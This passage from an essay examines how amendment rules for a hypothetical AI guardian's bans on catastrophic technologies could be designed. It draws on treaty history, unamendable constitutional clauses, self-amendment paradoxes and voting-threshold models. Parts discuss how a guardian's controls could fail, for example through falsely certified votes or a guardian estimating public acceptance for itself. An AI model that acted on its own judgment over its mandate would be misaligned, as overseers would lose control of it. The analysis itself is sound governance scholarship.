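A guardian's designers could copy the requirement for replacement rules, but not the option to leave. If one country could leave the ban on self-copying machines, the machines could spread from there to all the others. A safer way to discourage blocking would be to hold a worldwide referendum on any change that was adopted but then blocked, and to keep the ban in force until people voted.

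### Rules with an end date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years. A conference then had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty had no default if no option won a majority, and lawyers disagreed about what would happen then.

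In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons received promises in return, including a stronger review process, a treaty banning nuclear tests, and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They gave up the end date, which had given them something to bargain with, for promises that others could later neglect.

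The parties still meet about every five years, but the treaty now continues whatever the review's outcome. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on wording that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the proposed Middle Eastern zone, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied.

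These documents need consensus, and little changes when none is adopted, so a country can block one without losing much. RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the 2026 conference's failure to adopt one as a tragedy. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called it disastrous. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) thought the treaty had lost legitimacy but would continue to exist.

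The pursuit of consensus also weakened the text. Successive drafts dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, along with concern about North Korea's weapons. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, because a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. Reviewing each ban separately would give a guardian's mandate some protection against one dispute deadlocking the whole review.

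New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed a single five-year extension, which the two countries used in 2021. President Putin supported a further extension in September 2025, but President Trump later called the treaty badly negotiated and told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires," according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

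The limits kept some influence after that day. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But in October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue on the subject (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president Xi Jinping promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan to negotiate limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to speak of renewed arms-control dialogue (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026).

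An end date meant to force negotiation works only on people who prefer the limits on offer to no limits. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to join. Trump's government only had to wait for New START to expire to end the old limits. A lapse under a guardian would be more dangerous because a guardian's ban restrains everyone, while New START restrained two governments that could watch each other.

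End dates can also be removed. In 1979 the International Whaling Commission created a sanctuary in the Indian Ocean for ten years. Its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989) extended the ban on commercial whaling there until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise", and in 1992 the commission removed the end date. As with the NPT, the people renewing a rule that would have lapsed by default made it continue by default. An amendment rule should specify whether a renewal vote can make this change, because it makes the rule harder to loosen from then on.

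The default must also cover reviews that never reach a vote. Viet did not put the final NPT document forward because he saw there was no consensus, and Grenada's withdrawal ended the whaling proposal in Hobart. If a guardian's ban changed only when a vote failed, someone would have to decide whether a withdrawn proposal counted as a failed vote.

### How often to hold reviews

Frequent reviews lift mistaken bans sooner, but they also create more chances to release a catastrophic technology. The table below compares review intervals over a century, using the earlier illustrative rates of 30 per cent per review for releasing safe machines and 1 per cent for releasing catastrophic ones. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that the machines are catastrophic, and that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of the benefits of safe machines. The last column combines the losses from delay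 and catastrophe.

| Years between reviews | Average years that safe machines stay under the ban | Chance of releasing catastrophic machines | Expected loss, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 66 |
| 2 | 7 | 39% | 45 |
| 5 | 17 | 18% | 33 |
| 10 | 32 | 10% | 39 |
| 20 | 55 | 5% | 55 |

The best interval is about six years, and a simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Let q be the probability that the machines are catastrophic, p and s the chances per review of releasing catastrophic and safe machines, L the loss from a catastrophe, b the yearly benefit of safe machines, and H the number of years considered. With reviews every T years, safe machines wait about T/s years, and the chance of a wrongful release is about pH/T. The expected loss is therefore roughly

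(1 − q)bT/s + qLpH/T,

which is smallest when T = √(qLpHs/((1 − q)b)), or 5.8 years here. Because of the square root, a catastrophe four times as bad only doubles the best interval.

The formula works only if T is much shorter than H. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad as in the table, no fixed interval between reviews would do much better than having no reviews that century. People would then need more accurate reviews, because spacing them out would no longer help enough.

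Miotti's draft treaty to cap computing power is an early example of periodic review for AI. Its yearly reviews are mainly meant to lower the cap, and frequent reviews make more sense for tightening a ban than for loosening it. A yearly chance to loosen a ban would do badly in the table. A guardian's rule could allow tightening every year and loosening much less often.

Miotti's draft sets no voting rule for these conferences and no default if they deadlock. It also has no end date, so after a deadlock the cap would presumably stay where it was. The ban would then loosen as algorithms improved, even though its text hadn't changed.

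### Longer intervals after each refusal

Fixed intervals don't change with what people learn from earlier refusals. If the first review came after one year and each refusal doubled the wait, reviews would fall in years 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. On the same assumptions, safe machines would stay under the ban for 21 years on average, the chance of a wrongful release would be 6 per cent, and the expected loss would be 24 years of benefit, less than with any fixed interval. Most safe machines would be approved in the early reviews. After six refusals, the chance that the machines are catastrophic would have risen from 10 to 47 per cent, so it makes sense to hold reviews less often.

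In 10,000 years there would be 13 reviews and a 12 per cent chance of a wrongful release, whereas reviews every five years would make a wrongful release practically certain.

But this advantage depends on the early reviews being independent, and the same experts would probably discuss the same evidence at two reviews held a year or two apart. If the first interval were five years and each refusal doubled it, the expected loss would be 41 years of benefit, more than with reviews every five years. Lengthening the interval by a quarter each time would reduce the loss to 31 years. So the first interval should be long enough for new evidence to appear, and later ones should grow slowly unless the possible catastrophe is very large.

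A deadlock should probably leave the interval before the next review unchanged. If it counted as a refusal, people who blocked a decision would get a longer wait as well as the default outcome.

### Reviews triggered by evidence

As the intervals between reviews lengthen, new evidence can wait longer to be considered. If engineers in year 64 found a reliable way to recall escaped machines, the next review would not come until year 127. An amendment rule could therefore allow an earlier review when certain evidence appears.

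Reviews triggered by evidence would work much better than scheduled ones, provided the trigger is good. Suppose that in any year the required evidence has a 10 per cent chance of appearing if the machines are safe, and a 0.5 per cent chance if they are catastrophic. Safe machines would then stay banned for about 32 years on average, the same as with reviews every ten years. Catastrophic machines would seldom get a review, so the chance of releasing them within a century would fall from about 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

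This assumes that voters judge the machines as accurately as before when the trigger was a false alarm. They probably would not, because evidence that misled the people who checked the trigger could easily mislead voters too. If voters approved catastrophic machines in 20 per cent of such reviews, the chance of a wrongful release would return to almost 10 per cent. The people who check the evidence should therefore repeat the experiment instead of only reading the applicant's results.

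The people who refuse a proposal could also name the evidence that would reopen the question, such as a recall test that two independent laboratories have passed. This would make it harder for supporters to bring back the same argument under a new title. But opponents could name evidence that the ban makes impossible to gather, such as ten years of accident-free use. The named evidence should therefore only bring the next scheduled review forward, so that people still reconsider the ban on schedule if the evidence never comes.

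## Prohibitions that no procedure can amend

Scheduled and triggered reviews both assume that people may one day lift the ban on self-copying machines. An unamendable clause is one that the amendment rule does not allow anyone to change. If such a clause covered the ban, no vote could lift it, however large the majority or strong the evidence. Many constitutions have unamendable clauses, though people have repeatedly found ways around them.

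### Germany's eternity clause

Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, normally takes two thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that abolishes the division of the country into federal states or changes the principles in Articles 1 and 20. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) lists those principles as democracy, the rule of law, the social state, republicanism, federalism and the core of the basic rights that human dignity requires.

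Garlicki and Roznai explain in *Introduction* (2019) that the drafters of Germany's Basic Law had the Weimar Republic in mind. Weimar's constitution let a two-thirds majority change almost anything, and in March 1933 the Reichstag used such a majority to pass the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament. An eternity clause might not have stopped this. The police had already arrested many opposition deputies, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote.

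Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In December 1970 it upheld one that allowed secret surveillance of post and telephone calls without review by a judge, with three justices dissenting. The court has been stricter about treaties. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, it held that German politicians may not let the Union decide the extent of its own powers, and that transfers of power to the Union must in principle be revocable. It also held that only a direct decision by the German people could make the country part of a European federal state.

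Much of what Article 79(3) protects keeps later decisions open, such as elections that give the opposition a realistic chance of coming to power. An unamendable ban on self-copying machines would take a decision away from every later electorate. The judgment also holds that citizens may not be subject to "a political authority that they cannot escape" and cannot influence. An AI guardian with an unamendable ban would come close to that description, although the judges did not have such a guardian in mind.

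### How unamendable clauses spread and how they fail

Unamendable constitutional clauses used to be fairly rare. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) found them in 17 per cent of constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013.

Judges have also created unamendable rules where the constitution's text contains none. In Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala (1973), India's Supreme Court held by 7 votes to 6 that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The judges listed different features of that structure. In 1976 Parliament amended the constitution to declare that its amending power had no limits, and in 1980 the court struck that provision down. Courts in Bangladesh, Colombia and elsewhere have since recognised unwritten limits.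 In 2019 Slovakia's constitutional court became the first in Europe to strike down an amendment for violating such limits, according to Garlicki and Roznai. If whoever interpreted a guardian's mandate had the same power, they could make any ban permanent without a vote. An amendment rule should specify whether it has any limits besides the written ones.

Honduras shows how an unamendable clause can fail. Its 1982 constitution banned presidential re-election, put that ban beyond amendment, and made it illegal to promote re-election, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he was preparing his own re-election, and in June the army removed him from power. According to an analysis that Landau co-wrote for the country's truth commission and reports in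 *Honduras* (2015), Zelaya violated the constitution by pressing ahead with the vote, and Congress and the military violated it by removing him.

On 22 April 2015 the Honduran Supreme Court set aside the presidential term limit and the provisions that protected it. Landau notes that the country went from some of the toughest presidential term limits in the world to none. In I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, Landau and a co-author doubt that the court had good grounds to remove even the restrictions on debate, and they find no support for removing the limit itself. President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

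The Honduran restriction on debate is a warning to the designers of a guardian, even though no coup or court could end a faithful guardian's ban. If people may not argue for lifting a ban, they are less likely to discover that it is mistaken.

Unamendable clauses have failed in other ways too. Portugal's parliament amended an unamendable clause that had protected public ownership of the main means of production. Turkey's constitutional court struck down several amendments, then became much more reluctant to do so as the governing party gained control of the judiciary. A series of small changes can also erode a principle, even if no single change is serious enough for a court to reject.

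Replacing the whole constitution removes every clause at once, as Hungary did in 2011. Such replacements are common. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, puts the median lifespan of a national constitution at 19 years. An earlier count from the same project, reported by the Illinois News Bureau, gave an average age of 16 years. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a median of 19 years would give a constitution about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a century. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because many constitutions fail early and the survivors tend to be more durable.

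### Why a guardian's clause would be different

Roznai defends unamendable clauses by distinguishing two powers. The people have a primary power to make a constitution, which no earlier constitution can limit. They delegate a secondary power to amend it, and can attach conditions to that power. On this view, Article 79(3) binds the institutions that act for the German people, but not the people themselves. The German court has left open whether a new constitution would have to respect the same principles.

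This defence fails under a guardian. An assembly of the people could write and unanimously approve a new mandate, but the guardian would go on enforcing the old one unless its amendment rule required it to accept the new one. If the rule did require that, the ban would be amendable, though perhaps only by a very demanding procedure. A guardian's unamendable clause could therefore be the first to bind even a unanimous people, assuming that the guardian is as durable as its designers intend. This is an inference from Roznai's theory, which he developed for human institutions.

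Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) discuss the worry that a constitution that is too hard to amend often breaks down. A guardian's mandate, however, might remain in force even if no one could amend it. An off switch would let people end the mandate, but this would be a bad solution, because to allow one safe technology they would also have to allow every catastrophic one.

### The case for a permanent ban

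The simplest argument for a permanent ban is that it removes the risk, which builds up over repeated votes, of lifting the ban by mistake. If nobody can vote on the ban, that risk stays at zero however long the guardian lasts.

A permanent ban also removes the reward for campaigning to lift it. If lifting a ban would be worth a trillion dollars to an industry, a campaign that raised the chance of lifting it by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth a billion dollars. Some of that money could pay for misleading research or friendly politicians. Companies would also have a reason to train engineers and keep designs ready for the day the ban ended. If the ban could never end, this spending would be wasted, and fewer people would know how to build the machines. That would provide some protection if the guardian ever failed.

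But some of the pressure would move elsewhere. Campaigners could argue that their machine fell outside the definition, and before the guardian was launched, people would fight fiercely over which bans to make permanent.

Another defence treats a permanent rule as an act of self-control. Jon Elster developed the idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. People might similarly foresee that a famine or a war would tempt them to release self-copying machines, and decide in calmer times to make that impossible.

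Stephen Holmes argues in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that a binding rule can increase the freedom of those it binds. Grammar restricts what people can say, but without it they could say very little. Inherited election rules likewise let each generation make decisions without first having to work out how to make them. This argument fits a guardian that prevents extinction, since extinction would leave no one to make decisions. It gives little support to permanent bans on technologies that would do only limited damage.

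The comparison with Ulysses is weaker than it first appears. He bound himself briefly against a danger he understood, and his crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens. A permanent mandate would mostly bind people who had no part in writing it. If births continued at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year, the people alive at the launch would make up less than 1 per cent of everyone who lived under the ban in its first 10,000 years. Elster came to doubt the comparison, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he acknowledged that constitution-makers are often trying to bind others.

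### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the living

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law, because the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from a table of deaths that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Rounding up, he concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right". The same calculation would give a longer term today, because adults live longer.

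Jefferson did not think the power to repeal old laws was enough. Legislators take bribes, factions capture public bodies, and each proposal has to get past various checks, so a majority may try to repeal a law and fail. He would presumably have objected to a guardian's ban that took a two-thirds vote to lift, and even more to one that nobody could lift.

But his principle also restrains the living. He wrote that the earth belongs to them "in usufruct", the legal right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning or destroying it. He worried that people who could leave debts to their successors might consume the earth's produce for several generations to come. A generation that released catastrophic machines would do something much worse. Jefferson's argument therefore supports a ban on machines that are in fact catastrophic, but it doesn't give the drafters the right to decide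 permanently, for everyone else, which machines those are.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison feared that a government with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, that regular revisions would create factions, and that the country might be left without a government if people failed to act in time. He also thought that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they made, and that some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, also benefit later generations. A ban that had kept everyone alive would be an improvement of this kind. But Madison added that the living should not owe more than they have received, and a mistaken ban might burden them more than it benefited them.

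Madison answered Jefferson's proposal that laws lapse on a fixed date by arguing that people tacitly consent to an old law if they live under it and show no dissent. This is a good argument against letting bans expire that way, but a poor one for making them unamendable. Silence is evidence of consent only when people could repeal the law. If nobody can lift a ban, people might put up with it only because objecting is pointless.

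Jeremy Waldron raises a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he was sure that his later wish to steer toward the Sirens would be a mistake, but in politics people disagree in good faith about what is right, even after long discussion. A majority that entrenches its opinion may think it is guarding against later weakness, but it may only be preventing people with better arguments from winning. Waldron was mainly criticising courts that overrule elected legislatures, but his argument also applies to a guardian. Drafters would have to show that anyone who later wanted to lift the ban was more likely giving in to temptation than acting on better reasons.

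### If the drafters were wrong about the facts

Permanent bans also rule out corrections based on new evidence. If NIH had made its first recombinant DNA guidelines unamendable, it could not have relaxed them two years later, whatever biologists had learned by then.

Whether permanence is worth this risk depends on how accurate the alternative would be. Suppose q is the probability that the machines are catastrophic, and L and B are again the loss from a catastrophe and the benefit of safe machines. Over its whole life, an amendable ban has a probability S of being lifted if the machines are safe and P if they are catastrophic. Permanence avoids an expected loss of qPL and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − q)SB. An amendable ban is therefore better if

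P < (1 − q)SB/(qL).

The table shows the highest P at which this holds, if S is 90 per cent and the harm from delay is ignored.

| Probability that the machines are catastrophic | L equals B | L is 100 times B | L is a million times B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.9% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 99% | 0.9% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 110 million |

A permanent ban looks very attractive on the right-hand side of the table, because no human voting procedure is likely to be as reliable as required there over thousands of years. But if the ban is permanent, B must include everything that people would lose by never having the machines, however long civilisation lasts. If settling other star systems depended on the machines, B might be nearly as large as L. The left-hand column would then apply, and a moderately careful amendment rule would do better than a permanent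 ban.

The strongest candidates for a permanent ban are technologies that are almost certainly catastrophic and would be of little use even if they proved safe. A high probability of danger is not enough to justify one if the possible benefit is vast, and the drafters would have to estimate both at the outset, when they knew least.

### Purposes, small cores and fixed terms

One compromise is to make the mandate's purpose permanent while letting people change the list of banned technologies. For example, an unamendable clause might forbid any amendment that permits a technology with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing most people. People could then lift the ban on self-copying machines if the machines turned out to be safe. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law similarly protects principles such as democracy without fixing the electoral system.

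The difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether an amendment meets the test. Suppose voters wrongly approve catastrophic machines 1 per cent of the time, and reviewers independently fail to stop them once in a thousand cases. A wrongful release would then happen once in 100,000 votes. Over a thousand votes, the risk would be about 1 per cent, whereas without the reviewers a wrongful release would be almost certain. But the risk is no longer zero, and it would rise steeply if voters and reviewers trusted the same faulty simulation. Campaigners would also regain a reason to spend money, this time on influencing the reviewers. To prevent gradual erosion, reviewers should compare the whole mandate with the original after each amendment, instead of judging only the latest change.

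A very small permanent core would avoid most of these judgments. If the drafters made twenty bans permanent and had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each, they would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one permanent mistake. With two bans and a 1 per cent chance of error for each, that chance would be about 2 per cent. A ban on viruses designed to kill everyone is a plausible entry, because almost nobody would benefit from building one. A ban on self-copying machines probably doesn't belong in the core, since safe ones could be extremely useful.

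A small unamendable core leaves most of the mandate exposed to bad votes, and it adds the least protection where voters would be least likely to make a mistake. Drafters would also need great discipline to keep the core small. Honduras used its strongest protection for a presidential term limit and Portugal for an economic policy, and the drafters of a guardian's mandate might be just as keen to entrench policies they favour.

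Even a small core of permanent prohibitions should rule out only amendments that loosen them. If engineers found a way to build a deadly virus that narrowly escaped a prohibition's definition, people would need to widen that definition. They could not narrow one that proved too broad, so the drafters would have to write in every necessary exemption from the start, such as for vaccine research.

The remaining compromise is permanence for a fixed term. Roznai describes how France's National Assembly made the constitution of 1791 unamendable for ten years. The monarchy it established fell within a year. A similar provision in the United States Constitution did hold. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Congress banned it from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The fixed term kept a settlement stable for about twenty years, but it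 also protected a terrible wrong throughout.

A guardian could enforce such a term reliably. While the term lasted, it would prevent any wrongful release by vote and weaken the incentive to campaign. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a trillion-dollar prize is worth about 396 billion dollars today if it is 19 years away, but only 87 billion if it is 50 years away. As the end of the term approached, the incentive would return, and so would the factions that Madison expected. A longer term also makes people wait longer to use what they learn. If engineers developed a reliable recall method in the fifth year of a 50-year term, safe machines would stay banned for another 45 years.

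## Changing the amendment rule itself

A high threshold protects a ban only if people can't easily lower the threshold. Suppose lifting the ban on self-copying machines takes 80 per cent of the vote, but changing that figure takes only 60 per cent. A group with 60 per cent support can lower the requirement to 60 per cent in one vote and lift the ban in the next.

Californians did something similar in 2000, when Proposition 39 cut the vote needed to pass school bonds from two thirds to 55 per cent. The proposition itself needed only a simple majority and passed with 53.4 per cent, less than the threshold it set (Barbera and Jackson 2000, *Choosing How to Choose*; journal version 2004).

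### Closing the two-step loophole

The obvious fix is to require an 80 per cent vote to lower the 80 per cent threshold. Raising the threshold needs a safeguard too, because a higher threshold for lifting bans might count as a tightening, which a simple majority could adopt. A frightened 51 per cent could then require unanimity for every future loosening, which would make the bans practically permanent.

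Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, propose a rule for changing a voting threshold. Lowering the threshold requires the support of the share of voters set by the current rule, and raising it requires the share that the new rule would set. Raising it to 90 per cent would therefore require the support of 90 per cent of voters.

As well as the threshold, the electorate, the default and the definitions need protection, at least as much as the bans do. Suppose lifting a ban takes 80 per cent of states, and 116 of 193, or 60 per cent, want to lift it. If they could expel 48 of their 77 opponents, they would make up exactly 80 per cent of the remaining 145. If they could change the default so that the ban lapsed unless 80 per cent voted to renew it, just 39 states could end it. They could also weaken the ban by redefining "machine".

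Lesser powers can have the same effect. Gafni (2025) warns in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* that control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make a higher voting rule ineffective. Vote counting is another weak point. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for software-enforced rules in buildings, points out that a constitution is only as reliable as the system that verifies compliance. If an official could falsely certify an 80 per cent vote, a faithful guardian would release the machines.

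The amendment rule arguably needs stronger protection than any single ban, because changing it affects every ban at once. In the earlier example of twenty catastrophic technologies, an error rate of 1 per cent per vote gave an 87 per cent chance of a wrongful release within a century. If an 80 per cent threshold cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, that chance would fall to 18 per cent, but a single vote to lower the threshold could undo the improvement. A long delay before a lower threshold takes effect would stop a temporary majority from using it straight away.

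### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that using an amendment rule to replace itself is contradictory. Peter Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) is about this problem, and its chapter *Self-Application* sets out Ross's reasoning as a deduction.

Suppose the guardian's rule is that an amendment is valid if and only if at least 80 per cent of voters approve it. Then 85 per cent approve a new rule that lowers the threshold to 70 per cent. Ross treats this change as an inference, with the old rule and the result of the vote as premises and the new rule as the conclusion. But an amendment that wins 75 per cent is invalid under the old rule and valid under the new one. The conclusion therefore contradicts a premise, which is impossible in a valid inference from consistent premises.

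Most people reply that the two rules are never in force at the same time. Ross answers that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so both must appear in the same inference. His solution is an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution, which requires people to obey the existing authority until it "itself points out a successor", and then to obey the successor.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the authority of law ultimately comes from acceptance by officials and the people they govern. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, another chapter of the book, Suber compares this to a contract, whose parties can replace a clause that forbids changes because the contract's force comes from their agreement. Suber thinks that Ross's contradiction may well be real but that it cannot invalidate a change people accept. By his count, 47 American states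 had amended their amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of those changes.

Lawyers can manage without a solution because people's acceptance of a new rule can settle the matter afterwards. A guardian can't wait for that, since it must decide at once whether to stop the next machine. If it estimated acceptance for itself, it would have the same weakness as Goertzel's Nanny.

Suber calls Ross's unwritten rule "comical" as an account of real law, but it is close to what a guardian's designers would have to write down. They could tell the guardian to apply the current amendment rule until people validly replace it under that rule, and to apply the replacement from a stated date. This instruction would probably have to be unamendable, or the same puzzle would arise about amending the instruction itself.

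The designers would also have to settle in advance cases that a court could handle as they arose. Suppose people vote to cut the threshold from 80 to 70 per cent, with effect in five years, and the next day 75 per cent vote to lift the ban. The rules would have to make clear that the 80 per cent threshold still applies and the ban stays. They would also have to specify what the guardian does if two incompatible amendments pass on the same day.

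Another question is whether people may use the amending power to abolish it. Hart called a power "self-embracing" if its holders can use it to limit it permanently, and "continuing" if they can't. With a self-embracing power, 80 per cent of voters could ban all future amendments, and nobody could undo the decision. A continuing power seems much safer for a guardian, since later generations couldn't ignore the ban as they might under a human government.

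Suber had never seen an amendment clause that explicitly allowed or barred its use on itself. However, some constitutions set a procedure for changing their amendment rules. Canada's 1982 constitution requires the consent of parliament and every province for such a change. South Africa's 1996 constitution requires 75 per cent of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces to change its founding values, and the same majorities to change the subsection that sets this requirement.

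### Which thresholds survive a vote on themselves

Even a protected threshold may not last if enough voters prefer another. Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule that requires s votes self-stable if no other threshold has the support of the s voters needed to adopt it.

Suppose ten delegates use one threshold both for lifting bans and for changing the threshold itself. Four want it to be six votes, three want eight and three want nine. Each prefers thresholds closer to their own choice.

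| Votes required now | Most popular alternative | Delegates who prefer it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 6 | They replace the rule |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | The rule stays |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | The rule stays |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | The rule stays |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | They replace the rule |

Thresholds of seven, eight and nine are self-stable, but stability doesn't show that a threshold is good. At nine, seven of the ten delegates want a lower threshold and can't get it. The safeguard that Abramowitz and colleagues propose would also make six stable, because raising the threshold to eight would take eight votes.

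Some groups have no self-stable rule at all. In an example from Barbera and Jackson, three of five voters want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the three voters who want two can lower it. If it is two, the other two voters can raise it back to three. Every other threshold also loses to an alternative. This cycle depends on a threshold below half. Barbera and Jackson show that a self-stable rule always exists if a group forbids such thresholds.

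In their model, voters choose a threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Those who are more likely than others to favour change want a lower threshold. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, everyone prefers a simple majority, even if that likelihood is only 1 per cent. This result assumes that voters dislike an unwanted change as much as the failure of a change they wanted. People who fear a wrongful release far more than a wrongful retention would probably want a higher threshold, even if they were all equally likely to favour change.

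Barbera and Jackson consider it dangerously simplistic to use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule itself, so they also study constitutions with a separate rule for each. Deciding by simple majority and requiring unanimity to change that rule is self-stable in every group. The median voter's preferred threshold is also self-stable if changing it takes at least a majority, but that threshold varies between groups and may change as opinions do. The common combination of a simple majority for decisions and two thirds for changing the rule is not always self-stable. In one group of 16, 11 voters would want to lower the majority requirement, which is just enough to change it.

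Requiring unanimity to change a guardian's amendment rule would keep the rule stable by letting any voter block a change, including one that would correct a mistake. The model doesn't address how people could change the unanimity requirement. A threshold somewhat higher than the one for lifting bans, such as 85 per cent if lifting a ban takes 80, would be less secure but would leave more room to correct mistakes.

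### Different thresholds for different parts

Using separate rules for decisions and for rule changes is a simple form of tiered design, in which different parts of a text have different thresholds. *Formalism and Democracy in the Design of Amendment Rules* (Landau, 2020) describes the choice between a single threshold and several as one of the main design questions in Richard Albert's book on constitutional amendments. A guardian's mandate could require 60 per cent to lift a ban on a technology that can do only limited damage, and 80 per cent for one that could kill everyone.

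Tiered amendment rules let designers accept a higher risk of wrongly keeping a limit only where wrongly lifting it would be worst. *An institutional approach to constitutional rigidity* gives an example with seven legislators that shows how much difference one more required vote can make. Suppose their preferred limits on the number of machines are 100, 200 and so on up to 700. If a change takes five votes, they cannot change any existing limit from 300 to 500. If it takes six, they cannot change any limit from 200 to 600.

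Tiers also create a new version of the two-step loophole. If 60 per cent could move self-copying machines from the 80 per cent tier to the 60 per cent tier, they could then lift the ban. Moving a ban down a tier should therefore require the higher tier's threshold. Moving one up should too, since otherwise a 60 per cent majority could protect a minor ban it favoured from repeal by a later 60 per cent majority. If a technology posed an urgent danger, a smaller majority could be allowed to move its ban up for a fixed period, after which the ban would return to its old tier unless 80 per cent agreed to keep it in the higher one.

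### When the electorate changes

A voting threshold can become stricter or laxer without anybody amending it. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. If a guardian's rule required the votes of 129 states, that would be two thirds today but just over half if there were 250 states. If mergers left fewer than 129 states, nobody could lift any ban. Requiring a fraction of states avoids both problems, but it gives countries a reason to split up for extra votes.

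A fixed fraction can also become harder to reach as the number of voters grows. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of approving a proposal that needs two thirds. The proposal passes about 48 per cent of the time with 9 voters, 10 per cent with 99, and roughly once in 100,000 with 999, because the share of voters who approve tends to be closer to 60 per cent in a larger group.

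Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, call this kind of effect voting rule inflation. The United States requires two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states to amend its constitution. If those thresholds were ideal in 1789, their model implies that by 2008 the ideal thresholds had fallen to 53 per cent of the House, 59 per cent of the Senate and 62 per cent of the states. They conclude that no fixed percentage can stay ideal as the number of voters changes. But in their model the ideal threshold is higher for more important decisions, and rises to unanimity if the worst outcome is bad enough, so the model gives little reason to relax the threshold for catastrophic machines.

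Letting voters change the electorate directly is riskier. Gafni drops Barbera and Jackson's assumption that all votes count equally. Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Each gets their way about 69 per cent of the time. If three of them exclude the other two, each of the three gets their way 75 per cent of the time, so the three have a reason to exclude the others and enough votes to do it. In one version of Gafni's model, only a dictatorship is sure to survive such votes.

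Gafni finds that voters who care only about making correct decisions keep almost everyone in the electorate, because larger groups judge better. The stable electorate shrinks as people care more about dividing benefits among those who can vote, and as individuals get better at judging. He suggests that if AI improves people's decisions, it could lead to a much smaller ruling group. Votes on a mandate would involve both motives, since people want to avoid catastrophe but a ban also makes some of them rich.

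Making it hard to change who can vote can exclude people unjustly. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted opposed letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 about two thirds were in favour, which would not have been enough under an 80 per cent rule. Designers could avoid many such votes by setting general criteria for the electorate at the start, such as giving every adult a vote.

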